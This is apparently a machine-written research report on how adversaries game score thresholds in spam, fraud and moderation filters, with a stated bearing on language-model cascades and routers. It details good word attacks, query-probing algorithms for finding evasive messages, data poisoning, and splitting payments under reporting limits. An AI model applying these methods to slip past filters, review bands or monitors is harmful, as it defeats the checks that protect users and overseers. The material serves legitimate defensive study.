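# How adversaries game score thresholds in spam, fraud and content-moderation filters, and what carries over to language model pipelines

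## What a score-based gate is and how it can be gamed

A score-based gate compares an item's score with one or more cutoffs and acts on the result. Mail providers use these gates to catch spam, banks to catch fraudulent payments, and social media companies to catch posts that break their rules. Some pipelines built on language models work the same way. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a stronger one takes over if confidence in the first answer is low. A router instead chooses a model based on the query, before any model answers. In all of these systems, a small change in the score can lead to a different action, so anyone on the wrong side of a cutoff has a reason to look for such a change. Threshold gaming means changing an item, or splitting it up, so that it falls on the favourable side of the cutoff.

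### From features to an action

A filter turns an item's features into one number. For an email, the features are mostly its words, plus details from the message headers; for a payment, they might be the amount, the country and the hour. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, computes the number by simple addition. SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains that the program tests each email against a list of rules, adds up the scores of the rules that apply, and declares the email spam if the total reaches a required score, known as the threshold or cutoff. The default threshold is 5 points, which the manual for version 4.0.2 describes as "quite aggressive".

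A gate with one cutoff allows only two actions, and operators often want more. An older SpamAssassin manual warns against automatically deleting mail marked as spam, because users will complain, and advises anyone who does so anyway to delete only mail that scores 15 points or more. A site that follows this advice has two cutoffs, labeling mail as spam at 5 points and deleting it at 15.

A second cutoff can also create a review band, a range of scores between "pass" and "block" in which the item goes to a person or a stronger model. Sending an uncertain item for this review is called escalation, or deferral. SpamBayes, another open-source filter, has such a band. It scores each message from 0 to 1 and by default labels it legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between, according to Nelson, Barreno and colleagues in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*.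 Somebody has to read the "unsure" messages, and a filter that labelled everything "unsure" would save its user no time. Nelson and colleagues consider too much "unsure" mail almost as troublesome as outright mistakes. Some email programs put "unsure" messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox, so the same score can have different consequences in different programs.

The large platforms also separate the score from the action. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company's systems may remove content when a violation is nearly certain, and they queue less certain cases for reviewers. Likelihood of violation helps set the order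 of the queue, along with severity and how fast a post is spreading, so a lower score may also delay a post's review.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless item that the gate treats as harmful. A false negative is a harmful item that it treats as harmless. SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages* calculates the rates in the usual way, dividing false positives by the number of legitimate messages and false negatives by the number of spam messages. If a filter marks 2 of 1,500 legitimate messages as spam and misses 30 of 1,000 spam messages, its false positive rate is 0.13% and its false negative rate is 3%.

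Moving the cutoff lowers one rate and raises the other. *On the effects of lowering your SpamAssassin threshold* (jmason.ie, 2008) measures this trade-off. One of SpamAssassin's developers wrote the post after a friend said he had lowered his cutoff from 5 to 3.7. The figures below come from that post.

| Cutoff (points) | Legitimate mail marked as spam | Spam let through |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.43% | 0.26% |
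| 4.0 | 0.15% | 0.91% |
| 4.5 | 0.10% | 1.13% |
| 5.0 (default) | 0.06% | 1.49% |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 stops more than four fifths of the spam that used to get through, but it multiplies false positives by about seven. The developers accept more missed spam because they consider losing a legitimate message much more dangerous. The table shows how the same messages fare at different cutoffs, but spammers might have sent different messages if everyone had used 3.0.

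Meta did the opposite in 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. He called this a tradeoff that would let more bad material through. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its work to reduce mistakes and partly to more people sharing such content. Meta had also switched off some automated systems and added layers of review, so outsiders can't tell how much of either change came from the thresholds.

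Error rates also depend heavily on the denominator. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts Facebook's enforcement precision, the share of its actions that were correct, at an average of about 91% at the end of the first half of 2026, which means roughly one action in eleven was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals in an earlier quarter at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures can be true because most posts never come near a cutoff. The total number of mistakes, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume*, rises whenever Meta acts on more content, even if precision stays the same.

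### The score as a sum

SpamAssassin's rule scores add up, and so do the scores of many filters that learn from examples. The classic case is the naive Bayes filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a 2005 study of how spammers could get past such filters, write its score as a sum of logarithms of odds:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ log [P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | legit)]

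The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each remaining term compares how often one feature Xᵢ, such as the presence of a certain word, occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. A word equally common in both adds log 1, which is zero. A word four times as common in legitimate mail adds log ¼, or about −1.4 with natural logarithms. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The terms can be added because of the "naive" assumption that features occur independently within each class of mail.

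Spammers can game a summed score because a word typical of office correspondence lowers the total by the same amount whether a colleague wrote it or a spammer pasted it in under an advertisement. Adding such words to spam is called a good word attack.

In an invented example, a gate blocks any message that scores 5 or more, sends scores from 3 up to 5 to a reviewer, and passes anything below 3. A spam message scores 5.7, and each innocent word the spammer adds lowers its score by 0.4.

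- One added word brings the score to 5.3, and the gate still blocks the message.
- Two words bring it to 4.9, and the message goes to review.
- Six words bring it to 3.3, which is still in the review band.
- Seven words bring it to 2.9, and the message passes.

Only the second and seventh words change what happens to the message. How many the spammer needs depends on how messages in the review band are handled. If a careful person reads them all, the spammer needs all seven words, but if the recipient's email program leaves uncertain messages in the inbox, two are enough. Which cutoff the operator moves also matters. Lowering the blocking cutoff from 5 to 4.5 would not stop the message with all seven words, because it gets through by scoring under 3.

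Real filters are more complicated than this. SpamBayes, for example, combines word scores with a statistical test instead of adding them, and uses at most 150 of the most informative ones. But Nelson and colleagues point out that raising a word's spam score never lowers the message's score. A spammer can exploit that kind of regularity even when words don't each add a fixed amount such as 0.4.

### Four things an adversary can do

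**Altering the item.** Evasion means changing an item at decision time so that a fixed filter misclassifies it. The seven added words are an example. Lowd and Meek distinguish passive attacks, made without feedback from the filter, from active attacks, which use it. A passive attacker makes educated guesses, for example by picking words that are common in news articles and rare in spam. An attacker can also practise on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target filter trained on other data. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, a passive attacker needed up to 150 added words to get half of the blocked spam through, while an active attacker needed 30.

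The altered item still has to serve its purpose, which limits what an adversary can change. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, discuss this for malware, where changing a single instruction can make the program crash. An adversary can change a spam message more freely, since a reader can skip a paragraph of irrelevant text and still see the advertisement.

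**Probing the gate.** Probing, or querying, means sending test items to a filter and learning from its responses. An adversary probes to find out which alteration to make; probing does not itself get anything past the gate. Its usefulness depends on what the filter returns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines query access as the ability to submit items and receive either labels or the model's confidences. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly sort attacks by whether they need the model's gradients, its confidence score or only its final label. Gradients show how each feature affects the output, and an attacker can compute them only with inside knowledge of the model.

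In the invented example, a spammer who can see scores learns by adding a single word that it changes the score by 0.4 and that one more like it will end the outright block. A spammer who sees only the gate's action learns almost nothing, because the message is blocked both before and after the change. Probing without scores therefore works best on items already close to a cutoff. It can also require many test messages. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but think even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that guards 1,000 accounts. The prober also needs to see what happened to the test messages, which usually means having an account behind the filter.

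An adversary can split an item into parts that each stay under the threshold. Suppose a bank must report every payment of 1,000 or more. Someone who wants to move 2,400 unnoticed can send three payments of 800. With sums of money, this is called structuring. The sender needs no feedback to find the limit, because it is public. The stated amount of each payment is true, so the deception only appears when somebody adds the payments together.

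**Poisoning the training data.** Poisoning changes a filter's later scores by feeding it misleading training examples. The adversary needs a way into the training data but needs no response from the filter. Nelson and colleagues assume an organisation that retrains SpamBayes periodically, perhaps weekly, on the mail its staff receive. Their attacker sends emails stuffed with ordinary words. The organisation correctly labels these as spam, so the filter learns to associate the ordinary words with spam and starts filtering out legitimate mail. This can help a spammer because a user who keeps losing real mail may switch the filter off. A broad version of the attack requires little more than knowing which language the victim writes in. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) reports that most published attacks seeking a more precise effect without inside knowledge rely on surrogate models.

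Researchers commonly divide attacks into those made during training and those made at decision time, as *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) does in its history of the field. Defending against one kind can expose a filter to the other. Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective against good word attacks, which happen at decision time, but retraining on incoming mail is how the poisoned messages described by Nelson and colleagues get in. An operator who retrains more often to counter good word attacks therefore has to check the training data more carefully for poisoning.

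### Secret scores and published limits

With a learned score, the adversary usually doesn't know the weights, the cutoff or an item's score, and all of these can change at the next retraining. With a published numeric limit, the adversary knows the cutoff exactly and can work out where an item stands before sending it, so there is no need to probe the filter or build a surrogate model. An adversary who splits a large item to stay under the limit still doesn't know whether anyone is adding up the parts.

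Many gates are only partly public. SpamAssassin's rules and default cutoff of 5 are public, so a spammer can install a copy and adjust a message until it scores 4.9. But sites and individual users can set their own cutoffs, and part of the score can come from a component trained on local mail. If a user has set the cutoff to 3.7, the message will be marked as spam even if that user's copy also scores it 4.9.

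Anyone with access to payment records can check whether amounts pile up just below a public limit, but when a spam filter's threshold is secret, only the operator can check whether scores pile up just below it.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show what a rational adversary would do under given assumptions about goals, costs and knowledge, but not whether those assumptions hold. It also offers little reassurance about defences. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the strong security proofs known from cryptography, and that operators tend to adopt protections because they appear to work. Laboratory tests can show that a given attack succeeds against a given filter and how much effort it takes. But they usually target a model in isolation, and *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) includes the objection that a real adversary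 has to get through the whole system around it. Even a successful attack on a live product may be weak evidence of danger if academics staged it, because, as *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) cautions, it may be unclear who else would bother. Field observation is the only direct evidence of what adversaries do, and it can differ sharply from laboratory results. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with industry, could not identify a real attacker who used gradients, and cites their slogan, "Real attackers don't compute gradients." For attacks on network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of the practice and names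 simple blind changes as the more practical method. Field records, however, miss the most successful gaming, because items that slip through unnoticed are never recorded as attacks.

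## What the theory predicts about attackers and thresholds

Most theoretical work on threshold gaming models an attacker who weighs the effort of altering an item, and any weakening of its sales pitch, against the gain if the altered item passes. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) presents an early model of this kind for spam filters, in which the attacker knows everything about the filter. In some later papers, the attacker has to probe the filter to find a way past it. In others, the operator publishes the cutoff or makes the filter's decisions partly random.

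### The cheapest way under the cutoff

The 2004 model is a game between an operator, who runs a naive Bayes filter, and an attacker, who can alter spam but not other people's mail. The operator's payoffs determine the cutoff. In one version of the experiments, the operator gains 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each missed spam message, and loses 10 for each legitimate message blocked. This operator does best by blocking a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. On the filter's logarithmic scale, the cutoff is log 5.5, or about 1.7. If the operator loses 1,000 instead of 10 for each legitimate message blocked, the cutoff rises to about 6.2.

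Dalvi and colleagues call the distance between a message's score and the cutoff the gap:

gap = score − cutoff

The filter blocks a message if its score is above the threshold. Each change the attacker could make has a cost and lowers the score by a known amount, so the attacker looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that gets the message through. This is easy if every added word costs the same, because the attacker can add words one at a time, starting with the most legitimate-looking, until the message passes. If costs differ, the problem is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly. Dalvi and colleagues can still get as close to the best answer as they like in reasonable time by rounding the scores.

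The attacker then applies a simple rule:

alter the message only if (cost of the cheapest sufficient changes) < (gain from passing)

The gain is how much more a delivered message is worth to the attacker than a blocked one. Suppose the gain is 20, and each added word costs 1 and lowers the score by 0.4. A message that scores 6 above the threshold needs 15 added words, so the attacker adds them. A message that scores 10 above it needs 25, which would cost more than the gain, so the attacker leaves it alone and the filter blocks it.

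If attackers follow this rule, little spam should score just above the cutoff, because attackers will have altered it. The altered messages should cluster just below the cutoff, because attackers add no more words than necessary. Spam that scores far above the cutoff should be unchanged. An attacker who is unsure where the cutoff lies would add a few extra words for safety, which would blur the cluster.

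### The Ling-Spam simulation

Dalvi and colleagues tested the model on Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They simulated three attackers, each of whom gained 20 points for every spam message that got through. The first lost 1 point for each word it added. The second lost 0.1 for each character it added, so it could add 200 characters to a message before losing more than it gained. The third could only replace words with synonyms, and lost 1 point for each replacement. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when the operator lost 10 points for each legitimate message it blocked.

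| Attacker | Missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No alterations | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, pays by the character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. Dalvi and colleagues designed an adversary-aware filter to anticipate this attack, and it missed 93 messages, one fewer than were missed before the attack. It missed 164 messages, about a third of the spam, when the attack used synonyms instead.

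For each incoming message, the adversary-aware filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that an attacker would have turned into it. A message that falls just under the cutoff because of a handful of innocent words therefore becomes suspicious. Conversely, a message that looks like spam but that a spammer could easily have disguised is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it. This explains why false positives fell from 2 to 0 against the attacker who adds words.

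For this calculation, Dalvi and colleagues assume that the filter has the attacker's costs and gain, that its training data are clean, that the attacker always picks the lowest-cost disguise, and that the attacker believes the ordinary filter is still running. The simulated attacker therefore behaves exactly as the new filter's formula assumes, which makes 93 a best case. A less predictable attacker could do better. If an attacker overshot the old cutoff by more than the weight of any single word, the result would no longer be the lowest-cost disguise of any message, and the formula would treat it as ordinary mail. The experiment includes no such attacker. Dalvi and colleagues think the players are unlikely to know all of each other's parameters in practice, but they consider rough guesses plausible.

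### What happens when both sides keep adjusting

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds. In each round, the attacker trained a new naive Bayes model on the filter's latest decisions and used it to choose the best words to add. The operator then adapted to the attack. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never stabilized, and the operator's average payoff alternated between two values.

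Once spammers add a set of innocent words to their messages, those words become common in spam, and the next model no longer treats them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammers then stop adding them, so the following model rates the words as innocent again and the spammers go back to using them. This cycle depends partly on the set-up, in which each new model learns only from the latest round's mail and spammers can only add words.

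Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, asked whether such a contest could instead reach a point where neither side wants to change its strategy. In their model, the attacker first chooses an alteration, then the operator observes it and responds with the best possible filter. An item that passes is worth 1 to the attacker, minus a penalty that grows with the amount of alteration. They simulated the model with six normally distributed features and a limited set of alterations.

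In the model of Kantarcioglu and colleagues, when both kinds of error carried equal weight, an attacker who altered nothing earned 0.193 per item. Altering items without penalty raised this to 0.495. With a penalty rate of 0.2, the best alteration earned only 0.204, and with a rate of 0.7 it earned 0.196, hardly more than doing nothing. So if the penalty is high enough, the attacker stops altering items and the contest ends, but the outcome can still be bad for the operator. When blocking a good item counted ten times as much as missing a bad one, the filter let so much through that the attacker earned 0.610 without altering anything. Kantarcioglu and colleagues conclude that operators should judge features by how well they work after both sides have adapted. They contrast checks on the sender's IP address, which is expensive to change, with checks on a message's words.

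### Finding one cheap item by probing

Real attackers rarely know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, criticised the 2004 model on this point and asked how much an attacker could achieve with test messages alone. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, can submit any number of test messages, and sees only whether each one passes. The attacker also knows which features the filter uses, an assumption Lowd and Meek call an idealisation.

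The attacker has an ideal message in mind, the one that sells the product best, and every change to it makes it less effective. The attacker wants a message that passes the filter and is as effective, or nearly as effective, as any other that passes. The number of tests needed to find it should grow no faster than some polynomial in the number of features and the size of the filter's description. An attacker who succeeds may still know little about the filter, because finding one such message doesn't require learning how the filter treats all the others.

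Some features are continuous, such as the proportion of capital letters in a message. With these features, an attacker facing a linear filter, which adds up weighted features as naive Bayes does, can proceed as follows.

1. Start with the blocked message and change its features one at a time to those of the passing message. At some point the filter's answer flips, and the feature changed last must matter. This takes at most one test per feature.
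2. Find the value of that feature at which the answer flips. If the filter blocks the message at 0 and passes it at 64, test 32. If 32 passes, test 16, and so on. Six tests narrow the flipping point to an interval of length 1, and each further test halves the interval.
3. From this point at the edge, move every other feature separately, in growing steps, until the answer flips again, and narrow down the distance in the same way. A feature with twice the weight needs half the distance, so the distances reveal the relative weights.
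4. Pick the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost, and change only that feature in the ideal message until it passes.

The last step works because both the score and the cost add up feature by feature, so changing several features never costs less than changing only the one that moves the score most per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek prove that the method gets as close to the minimum cost as the attacker wants, with a polynomial number of tests.

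**Features that are present or absent.** Most spam filters check only whether a word occurs, so the attacker can't approach the cutoff in small steps. Adding a word changes the filter's decision only if the rest of the message already scores within that word's weight of the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is a whole number and every word has a whole-number weight except one, which has a weight of 0.5. That word can change the decision only if the weights of some combination of the other words add up to exactly the cutoff. Checking whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known efficient method always solves it. In general, then, an attacker has no known efficient way to learn whether each word raises or lowers the score.

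The attacker can still find a good message if every change is equally bad for the attacker. The attacker starts with the legitimate message and lists every way it differs from the ideal spam message. The attacker then undoes any difference that isn't needed for the message to pass, and tries to replace any two remaining differences with a single new one. The search ends when neither step works any longer.

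Lowd and Meek prove that the search ends with at most twice as many changes as the best possible message. If the attacker is down to ten changes but four different ones would be enough, at least one of those four must close at least a quarter of the gap. All ten are needed, so any nine fail to close the gap, and the weakest two together close less than two ninths of it. That is less than a quarter, so the attacker can replace those two with the strong one, and the search continues. The full proof also covers changes that appear in both lists.

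### The Hotmail test

Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of this search on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which learn their weights differently. Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker could change only words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the data, or 1,000 random words. Each row in the table summarises 1,000 runs.

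| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median tests | Most tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

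The median message the attacker found needed 11% to 17% more word changes than the minimum, depending on the row of the results table. No message needed more than 1.5 times the minimum, well inside the proven factor of two. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs that failed at the start because the attacker never found a single word that flipped the filter's answer. Lowd and Meek think an attacker could usually avoid this failure by starting from a different pair of messages.

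The number of tests is a more serious obstacle. The median of 261,000 is well above the 100,000 that Lowd and Meek, in their study of good word attacks, called reasonable for a large spam campaign. A shorter word list cuts the tests by about nine tenths but requires more changes to the message, 34 words instead of 23 for naive Bayes. By the rule of Dalvi and colleagues, a spammer who gains 20 from a message and loses 1 for each changed word would make neither set of changes. Lowd and Meek designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse, and say that domain knowledge can reduce the number of tests considerably.

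The cutoff in this test was also strict, since each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. A more lenient cutoff would leave a smaller gap for the attacker to close. Lowd and Meek leave open what happens if the filter's answers are noisy or if the operator keeps retraining it, and they ask whether "the knowledge to defeat a classifier today" would be useful tomorrow.

### Complicated boundaries

A linear filter has a flat boundary between what it blocks and what it passes. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) studied filters whose boundaries can be more complicated. In these filters, either the blocked items or the passing items form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Some anomaly detectors work this way, passing whatever lies within a certain distance of normal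 behaviour and flagging everything else.

When the blocked region is convex and the attacker's cost adds up feature by feature, the items that cost at most C form a diamond around the attacker's ideal item, with two corners for each feature. If the gate blocks every corner, by convexity it blocks everything inside the diamond too, so evasion must cost more than C. If a corner passes, the attacker has found an item that passes at cost C. The attacker then adjusts C and repeats the test. By the paper's formula, seven rounds are enough to narrow a thousandfold uncertainty about the minimum cost to within 10%. With 1,000 features, each round takes at most 2,000 tests, or 14,000 in all. A refined version needs fewer tests, and for linear filters it also needs fewer than the method of Lowd and Meek.

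An attacker can evade the gate while learning very little about its boundary. The number of tests needed to map a general convex boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the number needed to evade the gate doesn't. An operator therefore can't assume that a gate is hard to evade just because its boundary is hard to reconstruct.

But some shapes make evasion hard. If the passing items form the convex region, as with the anomaly detectors above, the best method that Nelson and colleagues offer needs a number of tests that grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. For 100 features that is about ten billion tests, so the method is efficient only in theory. The difficulty also depends on how the attacker measures changes to the ideal item. If the blocked region is convex and the attacker measures change by straight-line distance, the number of tests can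 grow exponentially with the number of features.

These predictions assume that the filter stays fixed, that the attacker can test any combination of feature values, and that nobody watches the tests. Nelson and colleagues concede that their tests spread out from the item the attacker wants to send, which makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer, and that many real attackers would have to be more discreet.

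### Publishing a shifted cutoff

If attackers can get past a filter even when its cutoff is secret, an operator might publish the cutoff and allow for gaming in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies this option. Its opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can improve their child's chances by buying books that nobody reads.

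In the model, the operator publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether to change their features. Being accepted is worth 1 and being rejected is worth −1, so a person who would be rejected will change their features to be accepted if the change itself lowers their payoff by less than 2. This is the same condition as in the 2004 game, with a gain of 2. The operator wants each decision to match what the person deserved before any changes.

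For cost functions that Hardt and colleagues call separable, the best rule is a single cutoff on a scale that measures how hard a state is to reach. The operator shifts this cutoff to offset the expected gaming. Suppose a gate should block items with an honest score of 5 or more, and anyone can lower an item's score by up to 2 points. The operator publishes a cutoff of 3 and blocks everything at or above it. An item with an honest score of 4.9 can be lowered to 2.9 and pass, while an item with an honest score of 5 can only reach 3 and is blocked. People still game their scores, but the gate makes the right decision on every item.

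This solution forces people with honest scores between 3 and 5, who deserve to pass, to game the system. That might be acceptable in school admissions, where applicants know the rules and can prepare. It would cause problems in email, because most people who write ordinary messages don't know what a spam filter measures and won't adjust their wording. If only attackers alter their items, as Dalvi and colleagues assume, a cutoff of 3 would block every legitimate message that scores between 3 and 5.

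The result also depends on the assumption that costs are separable. The 2020 text of *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* says this assumption "appears unrealistic" because it implies that, for any two items, changing one into the other must be free in at least one direction. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, even if the operator knows the correct decision for every member of the population.

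That objection from *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) also applies to spam, because a sender can lose something both by replacing a blunt sales word with a vague one and by doing the reverse.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They set by hand how difficult each change to a review would be for a spammer. Removing a web address, for instance, was rated hard because the spam would lose its purpose, while adding words was rated easy. Their method beat a standard linear classifier even with a small amount of gaming and with errors in the assumed difficulties. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeated the set-up and found that the accuracy of a classifier that ignores gaming fell from 81% to about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Both studies simulated the gaming,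 so the drop shows what spammers would do if they faced those difficulties and responded perfectly.

Hardt and colleagues don't regard secrecy as a robust defence, because details leak and outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions. But they allow that analysis may show that, for some problems, a good rule has to be secret.

### Making the gate random

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) gives a more general reason not to rely on secrecy. It proves that if an operator can efficiently learn a type of filter from examples, an attacker who sees enough of the filter's decisions can efficiently learn to imitate it. The attacker can use the same learning method as the operator, and has an easier task because a perfect imitation is known to exist.

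This is compatible with the hardness result of Lowd and Meek because the two concern different tasks. The imitation only has to match the filter's decisions on nearly all typical items, whereas Lowd and Meek showed that it is hard to learn the role of every word, including words that almost never affect a decision. An imitation that works on typical mail could still misclassify a heavily altered message near the cutoff.

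An operator can make imitation harder by choosing at random between two filters for each item. If the filters disagree on a share Δ of items, and the operator uses the first with probability p, the attacker's best imitation is wrong on this share of items:

error = Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

If the filters disagree on 10% of items and the operator chooses between them with a fair coin toss, the attacker's error is 5%. Accurate filters mostly agree, so an accurate pair leaves the attacker with little uncertainty. Vorobeychik and Li saw this in tests on the Enron email collection, where randomising between two filters that used different features made them harder to imitate, but the effect shrank as the filters received more training data.

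Whether to randomise depends on the attack. Against a targeted attack, where the attacker crafts one item to get past one of the two filters, choosing between the filters with a fair coin is always best in their model. The attack still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, or 95% if the filters disagree on 10% of items. Against indiscriminate attacks, which they think better describe most spam, the operator should usually just run the more accurate filter.

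Randomising the cutoff itself helps even less against an attacker who knows the range. Suppose an operator switches between cutoffs of 4.5 and 5 on the same score. Any item below 4.5 passes both, so the attacker aims below 4.5, which means lowering the score by an extra half point. Vorobeychik and Li note that an attacker who can find an item that gets past every filter in the mix succeeds every time. Random answers would slow down an attacker who is still searching for the edge, since a single test near it would no longer be conclusive, but the attacker could repeat the test.

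### Adding a review band

The gates in these models only pass or block. The derivation below extends the rule of Dalvi and colleagues to a gate that also has a review band. The derivation is original to this report, and no experiment has tested it.

Let G be the attacker's gain if an item gets through. Getting it out of the blocked range and into the review band costs b, and getting it all the way into the passing range costs p, which is larger. A reviewer who sees the item lets it through by mistake with probability q, the reviewer's miss rate. The attacker has three options:

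- Leave the item alone, and earn 0.
- Stop in the review band, and earn qG − b on average.
- Go all the way, and earn G − p.

Stopping in the band beats going all the way if qG − b > G − p, which rearranges to:

q > 1 − (p − b)/G

For the message with 5.7 points in the earlier example, reaching the band took two words and passing took seven. With a cost of 1 per word and a gain of 20, adding all seven words earns 13 and stopping in the band earns 20q − 2. The attacker therefore stops in the band when q exceeds 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. If the reviewer catches more than a quarter of such messages, the attacker adds the other five words and the reviewer never sees the message.

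The critical miss rate depends on the attacker's gain, G. If G is below 7, moving past the band is a net loss, so the attacker chooses between stopping in the band and doing nothing, and stops in the band if the miss rate q exceeds b/G.

| Gain from getting through | Earnings from going all the way | Attacker stops in the band if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.50 |
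| 20 | 13 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 93 | 0.95 |

Attackers with a lot to gain avoid all but the most careless reviewers, while those with modest gains are more willing to risk review. An operator who judges the threat by the review queue could therefore miss the attackers with the most to gain, because their items already score in the passing range.

If the operator lowers the passing cutoff from 3 to 1, the attacker needs twelve words to pass instead of seven, and the critical miss rate for a gain of 20 falls from 0.75 to 0.50. More attackers then stop in the band, where a reviewer can catch them, but more legitimate items land there too. If the extra work makes reviewers careless, the miss rate q rises and the band becomes even more attractive to attackers. Penalties make it less attractive. At the original cutoff, if an attacker whose message the reviewer catches also loses an account worth 10,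 the critical miss rate rises from 0.75 to about 0.83.

The derivation assumes that the attacker knows both cutoffs, the effect of each word and the reviewer's miss rate, and cares only about average earnings. It also assumes that the gate stays fixed, that the attacker sends each item once, that waiting for a review costs nothing, and that without a penalty a caught item costs the attacker only the words added to it. The most doubtful assumption may be that q is the same for every item in the band. A person might find a message with several irrelevant words more suspicious than one with two. A stronger model acting as reviewer might respond to the same added words as the first filter, and the attacker could then raise q by adding more.

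## Experiments on spam filters

In the models above, the spammer either knows which words lower a message's score or can work it out. From 2004 on, researchers tested how hard this is in practice, starting with the crudest method, which is to add words at random.

### Random words and common words

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks he tried in 2004 on POPFile, his own Bayesian filter. In the passive attack, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the active attack, each message also carried a web bug, a remote image that loads when somebody opens the message, so the sender can see that it arrived. He used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter on the added words. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through.

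He called the active attack impractical, and 10,000 messages is a lot to send for access to one inbox. Paul Graham, who helped make Bayesian filters popular, had argued in 2002 that they were safe for a related reason. The most innocent words in a person's mail, such as friends' names and terms used at work, differ for each recipient, and spammers have no way of knowing them. This argument is weaker if thousands of people share one filter, because a spammer can then use the same words on all of them.

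Wittel and Wu ran a larger passive test, also in 2004, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They took a very short advertisement for a spyware remover and added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 versions for each number of words. One set of versions used random dictionary words and another used common English words. They ran both sets through two filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes. SpamBayes labels uncertain messages "unsure", and the table shows how it labelled each group of 1,000.

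| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

With 50 common words added, almost every version had moved from the spam range to "unsure", but none had reached the legitimate range. With 100, most had. Random words had the same effect, but it took about four times as many. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes, which is true only for users whose email program leaves "unsure" messages in the inbox.

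CRM114 caught every version. Adding common words even raised its spam scores, perhaps because some of them formed sequences that CRM114 associated with spam. A word list that works well on one filter can therefore be useless on another.

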